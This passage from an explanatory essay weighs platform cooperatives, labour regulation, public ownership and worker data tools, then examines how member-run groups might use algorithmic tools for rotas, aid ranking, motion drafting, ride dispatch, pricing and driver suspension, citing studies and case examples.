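An exemption for cooperatives would also have dangers. Cooperators themselves worry about "fake cooperatives" and about large companies using small cooperatives to get round wage and employment law, according to *Navigating the implementation of the Platform Work Directive* by CECOP, the European confederation of industrial and service cooperatives. With an exemption, a delivery company could have its couriers sign up with a nominal cooperative that they don't control. The directive addresses this by requiring equal protection for people who work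 through an intermediary.

### What unions and workers' own tools can change

The delivery workers who stopped taking orders in Delhi won higher pay on an app they didn't own. Unions can often organise that kind of action faster than workers can raise money, write software and find customers for an app of their own.

The directive makes this easier by requiring platforms to consult workers' representatives before they introduce automated systems or change them substantially. The representatives can bring an expert, and the platform pays for the expert if it has more than 250 workers in the country. Platforms must also provide a private channel where workers can talk to one another and to their representatives, which matters to couriers who have no shared workplace. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) has prepared a manual on using the new rights, with model text for recruiting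 people who suspect they are falsely self-employed. But a platform can still go ahead with a system after hearing the representatives' objections.

Self-employed workers face another obstacle, because an agreement among them on prices can count as a cartel under competition law. Under the European Commission's 2022 guidance, self-employed people who work alone can make collective agreements with platforms about their working conditions.

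Workers have also built tools that give them more information while they keep using the company's app. In 2021, a tool called Para showed couriers for the American delivery company DoorDash the full tip on an order before they accepted it, which DoorDash's own app sometimes hid. Couriers could then turn down jobs that paid too little. DoorDash soon blocked the feature.

UberCheats, a browser extension written by a courier, estimated lost wages on food deliveries. It compared the distance Uber had paid for with the length of the route on a map. The basic calculation is:

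lost pay = (route distance − paid distance) × rate per mile

If a courier earns $0.60 a mile and the platform undercounts 100 trips by half a mile each, the courier loses $30. This estimate is reliable only if the courier took the mapped route, so it is better for finding trips to query than for proving that the platform owes money.

Pooled records can reveal a change in policy that no single worker would notice. *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) describes a tool built with workers for the American grocery service Shipt, which had introduced a new pay formula. Workers sent in screenshots of their pay, and software read the figures and compared them with pay under the old formula. About 40% of participants were earning less. They were volunteers, so the share among all Shipt workers may have been different, but the workers now had figures to use in their campaign.

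Unlike a cooperative, these tools don't need a new platform or new customers, which is a great advantage. But they depend on information from a company that can redesign its app to block them. In the EU, the directive should make that harder. Workers can now ask a platform to send the data their work generates, including ratings, to a third party such as a union, free of charge. In countries that haven't transposed the directive, workers may have to keep collecting screenshots.

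### Public ownership

Nick Srnicek, in *Platform Capitalism* (2016), argues that network effects and the wealth of the big companies make the usual problems of cooperatives worse. He prefers public platforms, which the state would fund and run as utilities. A government can borrow cheaply, cover early losses from taxes and keep a service running where it will never make a profit. It can also connect a ride-hailing app with buses and trains. James Muldoon, in *Platform Socialism* (2022), would combine several kinds of democratic ownership at different scales, with cooperatives alongside public platforms.

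In one experiment with public ownership, the Indian state of Kerala launched its own taxi app, Kerala Savari, in 2022, with a service charge of 8%. A public owner doesn't need to profit from drivers, and it answers to passengers and other residents as well as to drivers.

That wide accountability can leave workers with little influence. In a city with 600,000 voters and 3,000 drivers, drivers are 0.5% of the electorate, and candidates may win more votes by promising cheap fares. Voters also choose a city government on many issues at once, so an election is a poor way to settle a dispute about dispatch. The failure of City P is a warning, but an imperfect test of public ownership because residents were meant to own the platform. A public platform would also give the state detailed records of where people travel and work, which could endanger migrants if immigration officers had access to them.

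Public ownership does more to solve the problem of money than to give drivers control. A city could address this by reserving board seats for drivers, or by owning the software and letting a cooperative run the service.

### The cooperative reply

Advocates of cooperatives can accept all these laws and still think them insufficient. In *Platform cooperatives additional strategy empowering platform workers*, van Rosmalen calls the directive a step in the right direction but argues that legislators should pay more attention to cooperatives because it is uncertain whether workers will benefit from the directive.

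Regulation does not change who owns the platform or holds its data. Drivers may receive copies of their own records, but the company keeps everyone's and can use them to design the next pay formula. Workers' representatives can comment on that formula, but the members of a cooperative could replace the managers who proposed it, if they had time to follow such decisions.

Regulation may also fail where a platform's business depends on cheap labour. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, around a third of the French minimum wage. A platform that had to triple their pay would need much higher prices or far fewer unproductive hours, and would have strong reasons to look for a way round the law. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) see subcontracting as a structural problem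 in German food delivery. They support banning it by requiring platforms to employ their couriers directly, as Germany's upper house of parliament has suggested.

A platform can also respond to regulation by leaving the country. Deliveroo withdrew from Spain in 2021, shortly after a new law required delivery platforms to employ their riders, though it was also struggling to catch up with larger rivals there. Sceptics of cooperatives may think such a law is worth enforcing even if some platforms leave. Having another platform to join would help couriers who lose their work.

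A cooperative would have to sell to the same customers as a company platform. If people won't pay enough for a delivery to cover a decent wage, workers can't earn one by owning the app. They would have a little more to share if they didn't owe investors a return or if they spent less on advertising, but these savings may not triple anyone's pay.

### Where the routes combine

Co-op News reports that CECOP, whose members include platform cooperatives, campaigned for years for stricter European rules on labour platforms. Rivals that had to employ their riders could no longer undercut those cooperatives as easily, so Sandoval's argument about competition gives cooperatives a commercial reason to want regulation.

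A right to transfer ratings could also help. A driver with years of good reviews on a company platform could take them to a cooperative, which would then find it easier to vet new members. The cooperative would still have to decide how far to trust those ratings, some of which could be unfair.

Unions have also helped to found cooperatives. In Denver, a local branch of the Communications Workers of America helped taxi drivers set up Green Taxi Cooperative in the mid-2010s. A union can supply organisers, legal advice and a group of workers who already know one another. Cooperatives can also help to shape legislation, as The Drivers Cooperative has, and can combine member ownership with public support, as the state-backed Bharat Taxi does.

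In France, Club VTC is both a drivers' cooperative and a union. It is developing a digital tool for its members while supporting drivers who claim that larger platforms have wrongly treated them as self-employed. These roles may conflict, because Club VTC's own members are independent drivers and a broad presumption of employment might one day apply to them too. Its general secretary, Sayah Baaroun, told a CECOP seminar that it would keep going to court for compensation and see whether everybody ends up as an employee.

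## Arguments for and against algorithmic tools in member-run groups

Employment law can require a cooperative to explain its software, but the members still have to decide whether to use algorithmic tools. An algorithmic tool is software that ranks, matches, predicts, summarises or recommends. It may be a spreadsheet that sorts requests by date, or a large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text to generate writing.

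Much of the recent argument comes from people who want cooperatives to succeed. In April 2026, fellows of the Platform Cooperativism Consortium's Institute for the Cooperative Digital Economy published a series of short essays on their research. Most of the fellows who discuss AI have mixed views, and a single essay often gives reasons both to adopt a tool and to fear it.

### Arguments for using the tools

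| Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Volunteers' time is scarce, and software can do some of their work. | A group with software can help more people. |
| Members can inspect a written rule and apply it to everyone alike. They can't do that with a coordinator's private judgement. | Written rules, run by software, are fairer. |
| Good decisions need discussion, and a large membership can't hold one unaided. | Large groups need software to govern themselves. |
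| Useful tools improve a service, and people leave for better services. | A group that refuses useful tools will lose members. |

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues that software can save time in public debates. Reading and sorting thousands of comments takes a team of trained facilitators, whereas software can process another thousand with little extra work. A mutual aid coordinator who spends ten hours a week matching requests has the same problem on a smaller scale.

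The weakest premise in the case for these tools is that software does the volunteers' work, because it may only change what that work is. *Altruism as Infrastructure* (2026) studied volunteers who moderate a Bangladeshi Facebook group about studying abroad. Their tools cut some repetitive duties but added others, such as reviewing the tools' actions and maintaining the tools. If a tool cuts a coordinator's work from ten hours to three, but checking it takes two hours and maintaining it takes one, the group saves four hours, not seven. The group may also come to depend on the one member who can fix the tool. Defenders can reply that groups can share maintenance, as CoopCycle's members do, whereas each group has to answer its own messages.

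Advocates of cooperatives lend some support to the argument about favouritism. Scholz and Tortorici, in *Cooperative AI?* (2025), concede that charismatic figures and "tightly knit friendship circles" can have too much influence in a cooperative. They don't propose software as the cure, but a rule such as "oldest request first" would give members grounds to object when a coordinator helps a friend ahead of a stranger.

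The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that members can inspect the rule. They can check a list sorted by date, but not a commercial product whose supplier keeps its workings secret. A coordinator can also still favour a friend by typing "urgent" next to the friend's name. The best reply is that this at least leaves a record, unlike arranging the favour in conversation.

People may also trust software more than they should. In experiments reported in *For Me or Against Me?*, people who received an unfavourable decision thought it fairer, and accepted it more readily, when AI had made it than when a person had. These reactions don't show whether the decisions were fair. Readier acceptance could also do harm, since people who accept a wrong refusal won't appeal.

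Large cooperatives have too many members for everyone to speak at a meeting. If each of Subvert's 22,000 members spoke for two minutes, the meeting would last 733 hours. Citizens' assemblies, which bring together members of the public to discuss a policy, usually have only 50 to 200 participants, according to Enríquez and colleagues. In *Can AI Counter Degeneration in Large Cooperatives?*, Meyer suggests that members could talk in small online groups while a language model summarises the discussions for the board. At present, a few members may have far more influence than the rest. One manager told Meyer that whatever the two most influential members recommend "is usually what happens".

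*Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform on which AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent people. Enríquez and colleagues would not support this, because they think AI should inform people's choices but not make them.

The argument assumes that members stay silent because they lack a way to talk, which is doubtful. They may be busy, or satisfied with the board. Before Meyer's online meetings began, some members predicted that the meetings would attract "always the same people". A defender can answer that commenting for five minutes from home is much easier than attending an assembly, but only trials can show whether more members would do it.

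The last argument for the tools is that cooperatives need them to compete. In *Who Decides When AI Decides?*, Urrutia-Oñate reports a growing view among cooperators that they can't adopt AI uncritically but "cannot afford to ignore it either". A driver who waits twenty minutes for each job on a cooperative's app and five on a rival's will probably switch to the rival, regardless of who owns it.

The strongest objection to this argument is that a tool that is useful to a company may not be useful to a cooperative's members. CoopCycle deliberately left out customer ratings and surge pricing, and Stocksy keeps some clients because it refuses AI-generated images. In *Beyond Ethical AI*, Villela argues that the spread of AI is a political choice, not a technical necessity. The argument is also weak for mutual aid, because no competing app does errands such as collecting a neighbour's prescription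 for free. Defenders of the argument can reply that members are free to refuse a tool but may lose customers if they do. Scholz and Tortorici, like Sandoval, see this pressure to compete as a dilemma for cooperatives.

### Arguments against

| Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Members can't govern what they don't understand, and few of them understand the software. | Power passes to engineers. |
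| Matching people with help requires personal records, and those records can harm the people in them. | The group endangers the people it wants to help. |
| Judging need and trust takes knowledge of the people involved, and a score leaves most of it out. | Scores send help to the wrong people. |
| Members learn to decide together by doing it, and software takes away occasions to do it. | The group slowly loses the ability to govern itself. |

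Urrutia-Oñate, a member of the Mondragon group of cooperatives in the Basque Country, warns that expertise concentrates among the people who control the data. A cooperative that buys scheduling software may also adopt assumptions about decision-making that suited a different kind of organisation. The engineers may not be members of the cooperative, as at GrownBy when de Cler studied it.

The weakest premise here is that people must understand a system to govern it. Yao (2026) points out in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* that no society can expect everyone to master everything they depend on. Citizens delegate lawmaking and stay in charge as long as they can criticise and replace their representatives. In Yao's view, people affected by a system need a practical way to get reasons for a result, challenge it and have the system changed.

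Urrutia-Oñate proposes testing the software from outside as one way to get reasons for its decisions. A works council could take one member's details, change only whether she has children, and see whether her shifts change, without needing the supplier's code. Urrutia-Oñate's later report, *Trustworthy AI Governance in Cooperatives* (2026), argues that a cooperative's existing assemblies and councils can take on this oversight without new institutions.

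This answers much of the objection, but someone has to design the tests and explain the results. CECOP lists poor digital skills among the problems platform cooperatives face, so some power may move from the engineers to the few members who can read a test report. Urrutia-Oñate also accepts that a test can reveal a discriminatory pattern without removing it.

Alex Hanna and Tina Park argue in *Against Scale* that software built to grow turns people into data points. They suggest asking whether any system centralises power, including by extracting data. Yet they admire Bed-Stuy Strong, a mutual aid network in Brooklyn whose developers wanted technology that could identify neighbours who were elderly, had weak immune systems or lived with children. Tailoring help in this way conflicts with limiting data collection, because the tool has to record more about each person.

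The argument fails if a group can match people without keeping dangerous records, which is often possible. A driver needs to know that someone wants a lift at nine on Tuesday, but not that she is going for dialysis or has no immigration papers. The group can delete the entry on Wednesday. It can also limit who sees what; Telegram, which the aid groups in *AMINA* rely on, offers different levels of access. Critics can reply that even a bare list reveals private information, because three lifts a week to the same clinic suggest a diagnosis. A paper notebook has the same weakness, but only someone who gets hold of it can read it, whereas a careless volunteer can forward a spreadsheet to hundreds of people.

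In *The Trust Map We Need*, Ferguson gives examples of what a score can miss. A nurse knows who depends on refrigerated medicine, and a shopkeeper hears which households are running short of food. An online form that asked only for income and family size would record neither. Ferguson adds that some requests circulate more widely than others, and that those from visible or well-connected people can move faster.

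That last point also shows where the objection is weakest, since it assumes the group has better knowledge than a score provides. The nurse knows her own patients, but someone who moved to the area last month may know nobody. Ferguson doesn't reject software, and is working on a platform for disaster aid in Jamaica that would have trusted local people check requests. A critic can answer that the checkers may defer to the software. Urrutia-Oñate describes staff who review a system's output but feel unable to overrule it because they have no way to evaluate it.

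The argument about lost habits applies even to software that makes no mistakes. Yao assumes an AI that carries out every task perfectly once people have set the goal, and argues that people may still lose the ability to say what they delegated, judge whether they should have delegated it, and step in when necessary, which Yao calls "capacity dissolution". For example, a committee that has let software choose between families for three years may get good choices but be unable to explain a decision to a family it turned down.

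The most doubtful premise is that the delegated work taught members anything. Copying phone numbers between spreadsheets doesn't teach anyone to govern, and Yao accepts that some tasks can disappear without loss. Yao also argues conceptually, without measuring how much ability people lose. In the cooperatives Meyer is studying, managers and directors already made most decisions before the cooperatives used any AI, so software can't have caused the decline in members' decision-making.

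Software might even help members practise finding agreement. *Agora* (2026) describes a tool that teaches this skill using AI characters based on what real people have said. But Yao thinks people keep such skills only where using them has consequences, and a practice exercise has none.

### A rota for a community kitchen

Suppose a community kitchen has 30 members and 20 shifts a week, and someone spends three hours a week drawing up the rota. A program could fill the shifts based on when each member is free and share out the weekend shifts, leaving half an hour of corrections a week.

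Most of the objections are weak when applied to shift scheduling. The rule fits on one page, everyone can see the resulting schedule, and two members can swap a shift if the program gets it wrong. Members have to tell the program that they can't work on Tuesdays, but they don't have to give the reason. They also don't lose much practice in democracy when they stop filling in the schedule themselves.

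Members need to decide what the scheduling program should aim for. If it only aims to avoid empty shifts, and just two members say they are free on Saturday nights, it will assign those two every Saturday until they start saying they are busy. The members could vote for a different rule, such as one Saturday each before anyone works a second, and let the program apply it. In a worker cooperative, the choice would also affect members' pay, so they would have more reason to argue about it.

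### Ranking requests for emergency cash

Now suppose a mutual aid fund has $5,000 and receives 20 requests for $1,000 each. To rank them, it adds points for an eviction notice to one point for each child:

score = points for an eviction notice + number of children

Three of the applicants would score as follows:

| | Notice worth 2 points | Notice worth 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Mother of three, behind on rent, no notice yet | 3 | 3 |
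| Single man with an eviction notice | 2 | 4 |
| Lodger with no lease and no children | 0 | 0 |

Changing one number puts the man ahead of the mother, so members who vote on that number are deciding which of the two is more likely to get help. They can at least do it openly, whereas a coordinator who made the choice alone might never have to explain it.

The lodger has no lease, so she may never receive a formal eviction notice, although her landlord could change the locks at any time. A higher weight for eviction notices would make the formula more responsive to documented emergencies, but she would still score zero. One of the questions Hanna and Park take from Dean Spade is whether a measure leaves out an especially marginalised part of the group, such as people without immigration status. This formula might leave them out if they often rent informally.

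The fund could let software sort the list and have two members who know the neighbourhood make the final choice, writing down their reason whenever they depart from the order. It could also set aside $1,000 for cases the formula misses. Exceptions let favouritism back in, but other members can read the reasons and object. The reasons will contain sensitive details, so the fund should restrict who sees them and delete them once the appeal deadline passes.

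### Drafting the motion that members vote on

In the third case, 200 members of a delivery cooperative comment on a proposed fee increase, and a language model turns their comments into a motion. This saves the secretary a weekend's work. The members still vote, so the model's role seems only advisory.

But whoever writes a motion has power over the result. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions, a person who controls the proposals can dictate the outcome of majority votes by adapting each proposal to the result of the last one. Suppose three groups of equal size each receive $10,000 of a surplus, and each will vote for any motion that gives it more than it has now. Group A proposes $19,000 for itself, $11,000 for B and nothing for C, and wins with B's votes. It then proposes $29,000 for itself, nothing for B and $1,000 for C, and wins with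 C's votes. Even if a language model with no share of the surplus drafts the motions, the person who writes its instructions may have a share to protect.

The model can also distort a motion without anyone intending it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarising public opinions and found that they systematically under-represented minority views. Here, the draft might omit the views of the 15 riders who want lower fees for a poor district.

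Members who write with AI may not correct text that misrepresents their views. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write about political questions and then edit AI-written versions to reflect their views. Participants changed the AI text only 23% of the time. Readers who didn't know which texts were AI-assisted rated the writers of those texts 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. In a follow-up study, warning writers about such effects did not reliably change how often they edited.

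AI-generated drafts can also influence the people who work on them. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that topics suggested by an AI tended to appear in people's essays, even after accounting for text they had accepted directly. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports on experiments with more than 2,500 people, in which researchers deliberately biased an AI's suggestions. Participants' views moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale, and views shifted even among those who accepted none of its suggestions.

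All these writing studies tested people working alone. In a cooperative, opponents of the fee increase have good reason to read the motion closely and propose amendments, so errors may be easier to catch. This scrutiny is weakest for dull motions that nobody expects to matter.

Some precautions take little effort. Members can write down their own points before they see a draft. Mor Naaman, a researcher on the biased-suggestion experiments, does this before using AI. The secretary can give the model the same comments in a different order and compare the drafts, since *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* also found that order affects the summaries. The cooperative can print the main objections beside the motion and accept amendments from the floor.

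### Advice, reversal, inspection and the off switch

The three tools differ in ways that matter more than whether they use AI:

| | Kitchen rota | Cash ranking | Drafted motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it advise or decide? | Decides, unless members swap | Advises if people check each case; decides if they pay from the top of the list | Advises, but can settle the choice if nobody amends it |
| Can the group reverse the result? | Yes, until the shift starts | Rarely, once it has paid out the money | Yes, at a later meeting |
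| Can members inspect it? | Yes | Yes, if the group wrote the formula | They can read the draft and comments, but not how the model chose between them |
| Who should be able to switch it off? | The members on the rota | The fund's members, with a way for applicants to object | The members who will vote |

A tool's output is only advice if people consider it before making their own decision. A hurried volunteer will probably just follow the tool's list, even if the policy is to treat it as advice, as would a platform employee with too many flagged accounts to review. A fund that wants only advice from the tool therefore has to give its reviewers enough time.

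Checking matters most, and should happen earlier, when a mistake is hard to undo. The kitchen can publish a rota and wait for complaints, but the cash fund has to look for mistakes before it pays, because a member who is wrongly refused could be evicted before their appeal succeeds. The fund therefore can't justify using a secret formula, which would only be a nuisance in the kitchen.

Villela asks who has the authority to override an automated system in everyday practice. The International High-level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work, set up by the Spanish government, proposes in *Towards a right to shape AI* (2026) that workers have a collective right to approve or veto AI systems at work. A cooperative could write a similar right into its bylaws, for example by letting a tenth of the people a tool affects suspend it until the next meeting. In the cash fund, those people should include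 applicants, who may not have been at the meeting that chose the formula.

A right to switch a tool off is of little use if the group can't manage without it. Yao argues that an opt-out isn't real if it leads to delay or worse service. If nobody in the kitchen has made a rota by hand for two years, members who suspend the program on Friday may have no cooks on Monday. They could keep the skill by making one rota by hand each quarter, which would take about 12 hours a year.

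## Whether member control changes how work, pay and aid are allocated

A drivers' cooperative can vote on how it hands out trips. Dispatch software typically scores each free driver by adding up things the platform wants to avoid, such as a long wait for the passenger, and offers the trip to the driver with the lowest score. Members who control the software can change who gets work by changing which factors go into the score and how much each one counts.

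### Choosing between two drivers

Driver A is 3 minutes away from a passenger and has earned $180 today. Driver B is 5 minutes away and has earned $60. If only distance counts, A gets the job. Members who want to spread the work more evenly could add w minutes to a driver's cost for every dollar already earned:

cost = minutes away + w × dollars earned today

A's score is then 3 + 180w and B's is 5 + 60w. The lower score gets the job, so B gets it when w exceeds 1/60, and the passenger waits 2 minutes longer.

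| w | A's cost | B's cost | Who gets the job | Passenger's wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | A | 3 minutes |
| 1/120 | 4.5 | 5.5 | A | 3 minutes |
| 1/30 | 9 | 7 | B | 5 minutes |

Members can vote on w without using algebra. Setting it at 1/60 means accepting one more minute of waiting for every $60 difference in earnings, and most drivers will have an opinion about whether that is too much. They may also want a limit, because at 1/30 a driver who has earned $300 less than a colleague could get the job from 10 minutes further away, and many passengers would cancel.

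Computer scientists have designed several dispatch systems of this kind. *Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems* (2023) adds an adjustable weight for drivers' past income, and *LLM-ODDR* (2025) gives preference to drivers who have earned less. *Trading the System Efficiency for the Income Equality of Drivers in Rideshare* (2020) has one setting for fairness and another for revenue, and leaves both to "the policy designer". Uber could adopt any of these designs without changing its owners, but in a cooperative the members could choose the settings themselves.

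### What drivers need to know before they vote

"Earned today" could mean a driver's total for the day or their hourly earnings. If A has worked nine hours and B two, A has made $20 an hour and B $30. A rule that evens out daily totals would favour B and other part-time drivers, while one that evens out hourly earnings would favour A and other full-time drivers. *Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets* (Sühr, Biega and colleagues, 2019) examined both standards. Members have to choose between them before they argue about w. The cooperative also can't see what B earned on other apps that morning.

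Members also need to know how longer pickups affect the number of trips. A driver who normally takes 20 minutes from one job to the next can do three trips an hour. Adding two minutes to each pickup cuts that to 2.7, a loss of 9%. This matters on a busy evening, but on a quiet afternoon B would otherwise have been parked, so almost no trips are lost. Members could reasonably choose a high w for quiet afternoons and zero for busy evenings.

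Spreading income more evenly among drivers doesn't always make passengers wait longer. Sühr and colleagues used data from a platform with 1,462 drivers in an Asian city. According to the survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a method that considered both drivers and passengers improved income equality and waiting times together, because drivers happened to be better placed for later requests. This result may not hold in another city. A cooperative could rerun last month's requests with several values of w and show members the average wait, the longest waits and the spread of earnings for each. It should break down the waits by district, since a rule with a short average wait can still produce long waits in one suburb. *HCRide* (2025), a dispatch design tested on two sets of real trips, is meant to reduce such differences between passengers while respecting drivers' preferences.

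Old records can't show how drivers will react to a new rule. If priority goes to the drivers who have earned least, a driver can refuse cheap trips all morning and still be first in line for an airport run. Queues have a similar problem. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, when the driver who has waited longest gets the next offer, those at the front hold out for expensive trips, and passengers with cheap ones wait too long. Making drivers accept every offer would prevent this, but a driver could then wait two hours for a low fare. Refusing trips may not raise a driver's earnings anyway. A London driver quoted in *The Design of Centralized Matching Systems on Two-Sided Platforms* (2026) suspected that he earned less by being picky. Members could try a rule for a fortnight, look at refusals and cancellations, and vote again.

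They could also keep dispatch the same and share the money afterwards, as *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling* (2021) proposes. If A and B each put 20% of their earnings into a pool and split it equally, A would end the day with $168 and B with $72, and the passenger would still get the nearer car. The paper proves that its own version guarantees drivers a minimum wage. But A might resent giving $12 to someone who worked two hours, and drivers who expect to pay in more than they get back may leave.

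### Surge pricing, fixed fares and flat fees

Suppose that at closing time on a Friday, 100 people want a ride that normally costs $15, and 60 drivers are working, each with time for one trip. A surge multiplier of 1.6 raises the fare to $24, and 25 people give up. What happens next depends on whether the higher fare brings out more drivers:

| | Fixed fare | Surge, 15 more drivers | Surge, no more drivers |
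|---|---|---|---|
| Fare | $15 | $24 | $24 |
| People who still want a ride | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| Trips | 60 | 75 | 60 |
| Left without a ride at that fare | 40 | 0 | 15 |
| Total fares | $900 | $1,800 | $1,440 |

If more drivers come out, surge pricing gets 15 more people home. If none do, the same number of people get home, but the rides go to those who will pay $24, and $540 moves from passengers to drivers and the platform. Members can see which is closer to the truth by comparing Fridays with and without surge pricing.

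The drivers' cooperative Bharat Taxi advertises fares without surges, even though drivers collect more under surge pricing as long as the platform passes on their share. The Drivers Cooperative doesn't use dynamic pricing either, according to *Digital Platform Work*, a case study by the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work. The study reports that many drivers criticise dynamic pricing as opaque and blame it for lowering their earnings.

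Members must also decide how the platform charges drivers. Under a 15% commission, a driver who takes $200 in fares in a day pays $30, and one who takes $50 on a Saturday night pays $7.50. With a flat fee of $15 a day, both pay $15. Anyone who takes more than $100 a day is better off with the flat fee. If most members drive only occasionally, they can vote for the commission even though full-time drivers do most of the work. Before the vote, members should see how many drivers take more than $100 a day and what the platform costs to run. Publishing either arrangement would prevent the platform from taking half the fare on one trip and a tenth on the next without telling drivers.

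According to the European case study, The Drivers Cooperative takes a 15% commission, compared with 25% to 40% on company platforms, and sets minimum fares per mile. Up & Go, a platform for cleaning cooperatives in New York, keeps 5%. A lower commission doesn't necessarily mean higher earnings. A driver who keeps 85% of $200 in fares takes home $170, while one who keeps 75% of $240 takes home $180.

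Company platforms change their pay rules too. Lyft's guarantee of a minimum pay share for drivers increased driving hours, but Li and colleagues found that those hours became slightly less evenly spread across the area over time. A cooperative that voted for a similar guarantee would need to watch for the same effect.

The ownerless ride-hailing site that Henderson and colleagues built on Social.Wiki has no dispatch formula. The passenger can raise or lower the suggested fare, and drivers browse nearby requests and pick one. Nobody has to vote on w, but a passenger with little money may wait a long time for a driver to accept. Only one ride has been completed, which is too few to show how often that would happen.

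### Suspending a driver

An automatic deactivation rule suspends everyone whose score crosses a set threshold, such as an average rating below 4.6. Alternatively, other members can hear the case before the person is suspended.

Suppose 20 of a platform's 1,000 drivers cheat or endanger passengers. Its software flags 18 of them, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, or 49 people. So 73% of the 67 flagged drivers have done nothing wrong. If each of the 49 normally earns $800 a week and needs two weeks to get the account back, they lose $78,400 in total.

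Hearings before suspension would spare them that loss. But if three members each spend an hour on every case, 67 cases take 201 hours of members' time, and the 18 drivers who did cheat or endanger someone keep working in the meantime. To choose between the two systems, members need to know how often the software is wrong, how long a hearing takes, and what a guilty driver could do before it. They can estimate the software's error rate by checking samples of the drivers it flagged and those it didn't.

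A cooperative doesn't have to treat every case alike. After an allegation of assault, it could suspend the driver at once and pay part of their lost income until the hearing, while a driver with a low rating could keep working until theirs. A panel of drivers may believe a colleague over a passenger they have never met, so a cooperative might want at least one passenger on the panel.

Few cooperatives have published results for either system. The European case study reports that Asoclim in Ecuador and Ima Limpia in Colombia, two platforms for domestic and care work, do not automate deactivation or disciplinary decisions, and The Drivers Cooperative has a deactivation review board. Data on how often review hearings reverse a decision, or how long workers wait for a hearing, would be more informative than the existence of a board.

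### Bicycle couriers in Germany

*Chained to the App* (Schreyer, 2024) compares two courier businesses in Germany, one commercial and one run by its riders. The commercial business is a multinational food delivery company with roughly 7,000 to 10,000 couriers in Germany. Between 2017 and 2023, Schreyer held 12 interviews with 18 of its riders in three places, and studied documents and a private chat group. The rider-run business is a collective that had 15 members in January 2021. The pandemic prevented Schreyer from observing its work in person as planned, so the research there relied on documents, a four-hour conversation with two members and five telephone interviews.

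At the company, an app tracks each courier's status, past orders and progress towards bonuses. Software draws up the staffing plan, which employees then adjust. Couriers said the company was slow to answer their messages and sometimes didn't answer at all.

The collective uses CoopCycle's software, but members decided not to use the function that lets customers follow a rider in real time, because a customer watching a map can't tell when a rider needs a break or has a flat tyre. Nobody ranks riders by speed or number of deliveries. A rider who disagrees with the software's plan can agree on a different one with the dispatcher, who is also a member. All members can see the accounts and what everyone earns, and they meet every two weeks to make decisions.

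The collective and the company used software differently. But the collective paid only the German minimum wage, and its self-employed riders had to bring their own equipment, while the company employed its couriers. One member admitted that longer-standing members got more respect and that newcomers felt unable to contribute. Schreyer also warns that constant involvement can overload members. Some full-time riders chose to use Strava, a fitness app with its own rankings and rewards.

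The difference is hard to attribute to ownership. The collective had only 15 people. Six former Deliveroo workers had founded it specifically to avoid management by algorithm, and it admitted people who shared its principles. Legally, it was a partnership in which only three of the 15 held shares. The other 12 could vote because the group chose to let them, so voting rights and personal trust may explain more than legal ownership does.

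The company's riders also changed its software without owning a share of the business. They elected works councils, which represent employees under German law, and the general works council stopped the company from introducing Workday for riders. Workday is a personnel system that analyses employees' feedback and helps predict their behaviour. The council also negotiated limits on its use for office staff. This supports the sceptics who would rather strengthen workers' legal rights than found cooperatives.

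### Examples from other cooperatives

The European safety agency's case study covers more countries but makes fewer comparisons. The agency describes cooperatives in delivery, ride-hailing, cleaning and care, and argues that members who control the software can make it more transparent and safer to work under. Señoritas Courier, a delivery cooperative run by women in São Paulo, owns its algorithm and lets workers scrutinise it. In Madrid, the delivery cooperative La Pájara received the highest score in Spain from Fairwork, a project that rates platforms' labour standards. Asoclim scored 8 out of 10, the highest in Ecuador.

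The cooperatives in the case study were chosen as good examples, and the evidence for several of them comes from their own websites. The case study doesn't compare accidents, pay or suspensions in cooperatives with those in similar companies. Fairwork's scores are better evidence because they apply one standard to every platform, and the case study reports that cooperatives score higher on average. But a high score for social insurance or protective equipment is little evidence of how a platform dispatches work.

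It also notes that many cooperatives can't afford sophisticated software and coordinate through WhatsApp and similar tools. A cooperative may therefore have no automated deactivation only because it lacks the software. Such a cooperative hasn't yet had to decide whether to discipline its members by algorithm.

### What OpenCourier lets a local platform decide

OpenCourier offers small delivery groups shared software standards so that they don't have to build everything themselves. *Envisioning Alternative Futures for Delivery Work* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes its design, which centres on local platforms called instances. An instance may be a cooperative, a local company or a single courier. Common data formats allow instances to exchange couriers' delivery histories and reputations, so a courier can work for several instances or leave one without starting again.

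Each OpenCourier instance decides how to assign jobs, what to pay and which rules couriers must follow. The demonstration software includes three dispatch rules. The first picks the nearest available courier, so it would choose driver A over driver B. The second picks the most senior courier, and the third lets a dispatcher choose. None of them uses earnings, so members who wanted to vote on w would have to write a new rule or borrow one from another instance. But OpenCourier can export delivery data in a standard format, which an instance could use to calculate average hourly earnings before a vote.

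The standard also lets couriers enter preferences, such as an area or a maximum weight, but leaves each instance to decide whether to follow them. Liu and colleagues imagine Bob, a courier with a bad shoulder. He tells one cooperative about it so that the software won't assign him heavy orders, and he joins a second instance without mentioning his shoulder, for days when he feels better.

The standard goes slightly further on deactivation. The software requires whoever removes a courier to enter a reason. An administrator could still type "broke the rules", so an instance would need its own policy and someone to hear appeals for the reasons to be useful.

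Liu and colleagues built a working server, a mobile app and a directory of instances for OpenCourier, but they had not yet tried the system with couriers. Bob and the other examples are hypothetical. Their work shows that separate groups could run different rules on shared software, but not that couriers would choose better rules. OpenCourier doesn't require an instance to give couriers a vote, so the owner of a local company could pick the dispatch rule alone.

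### Designing a rule for donated food

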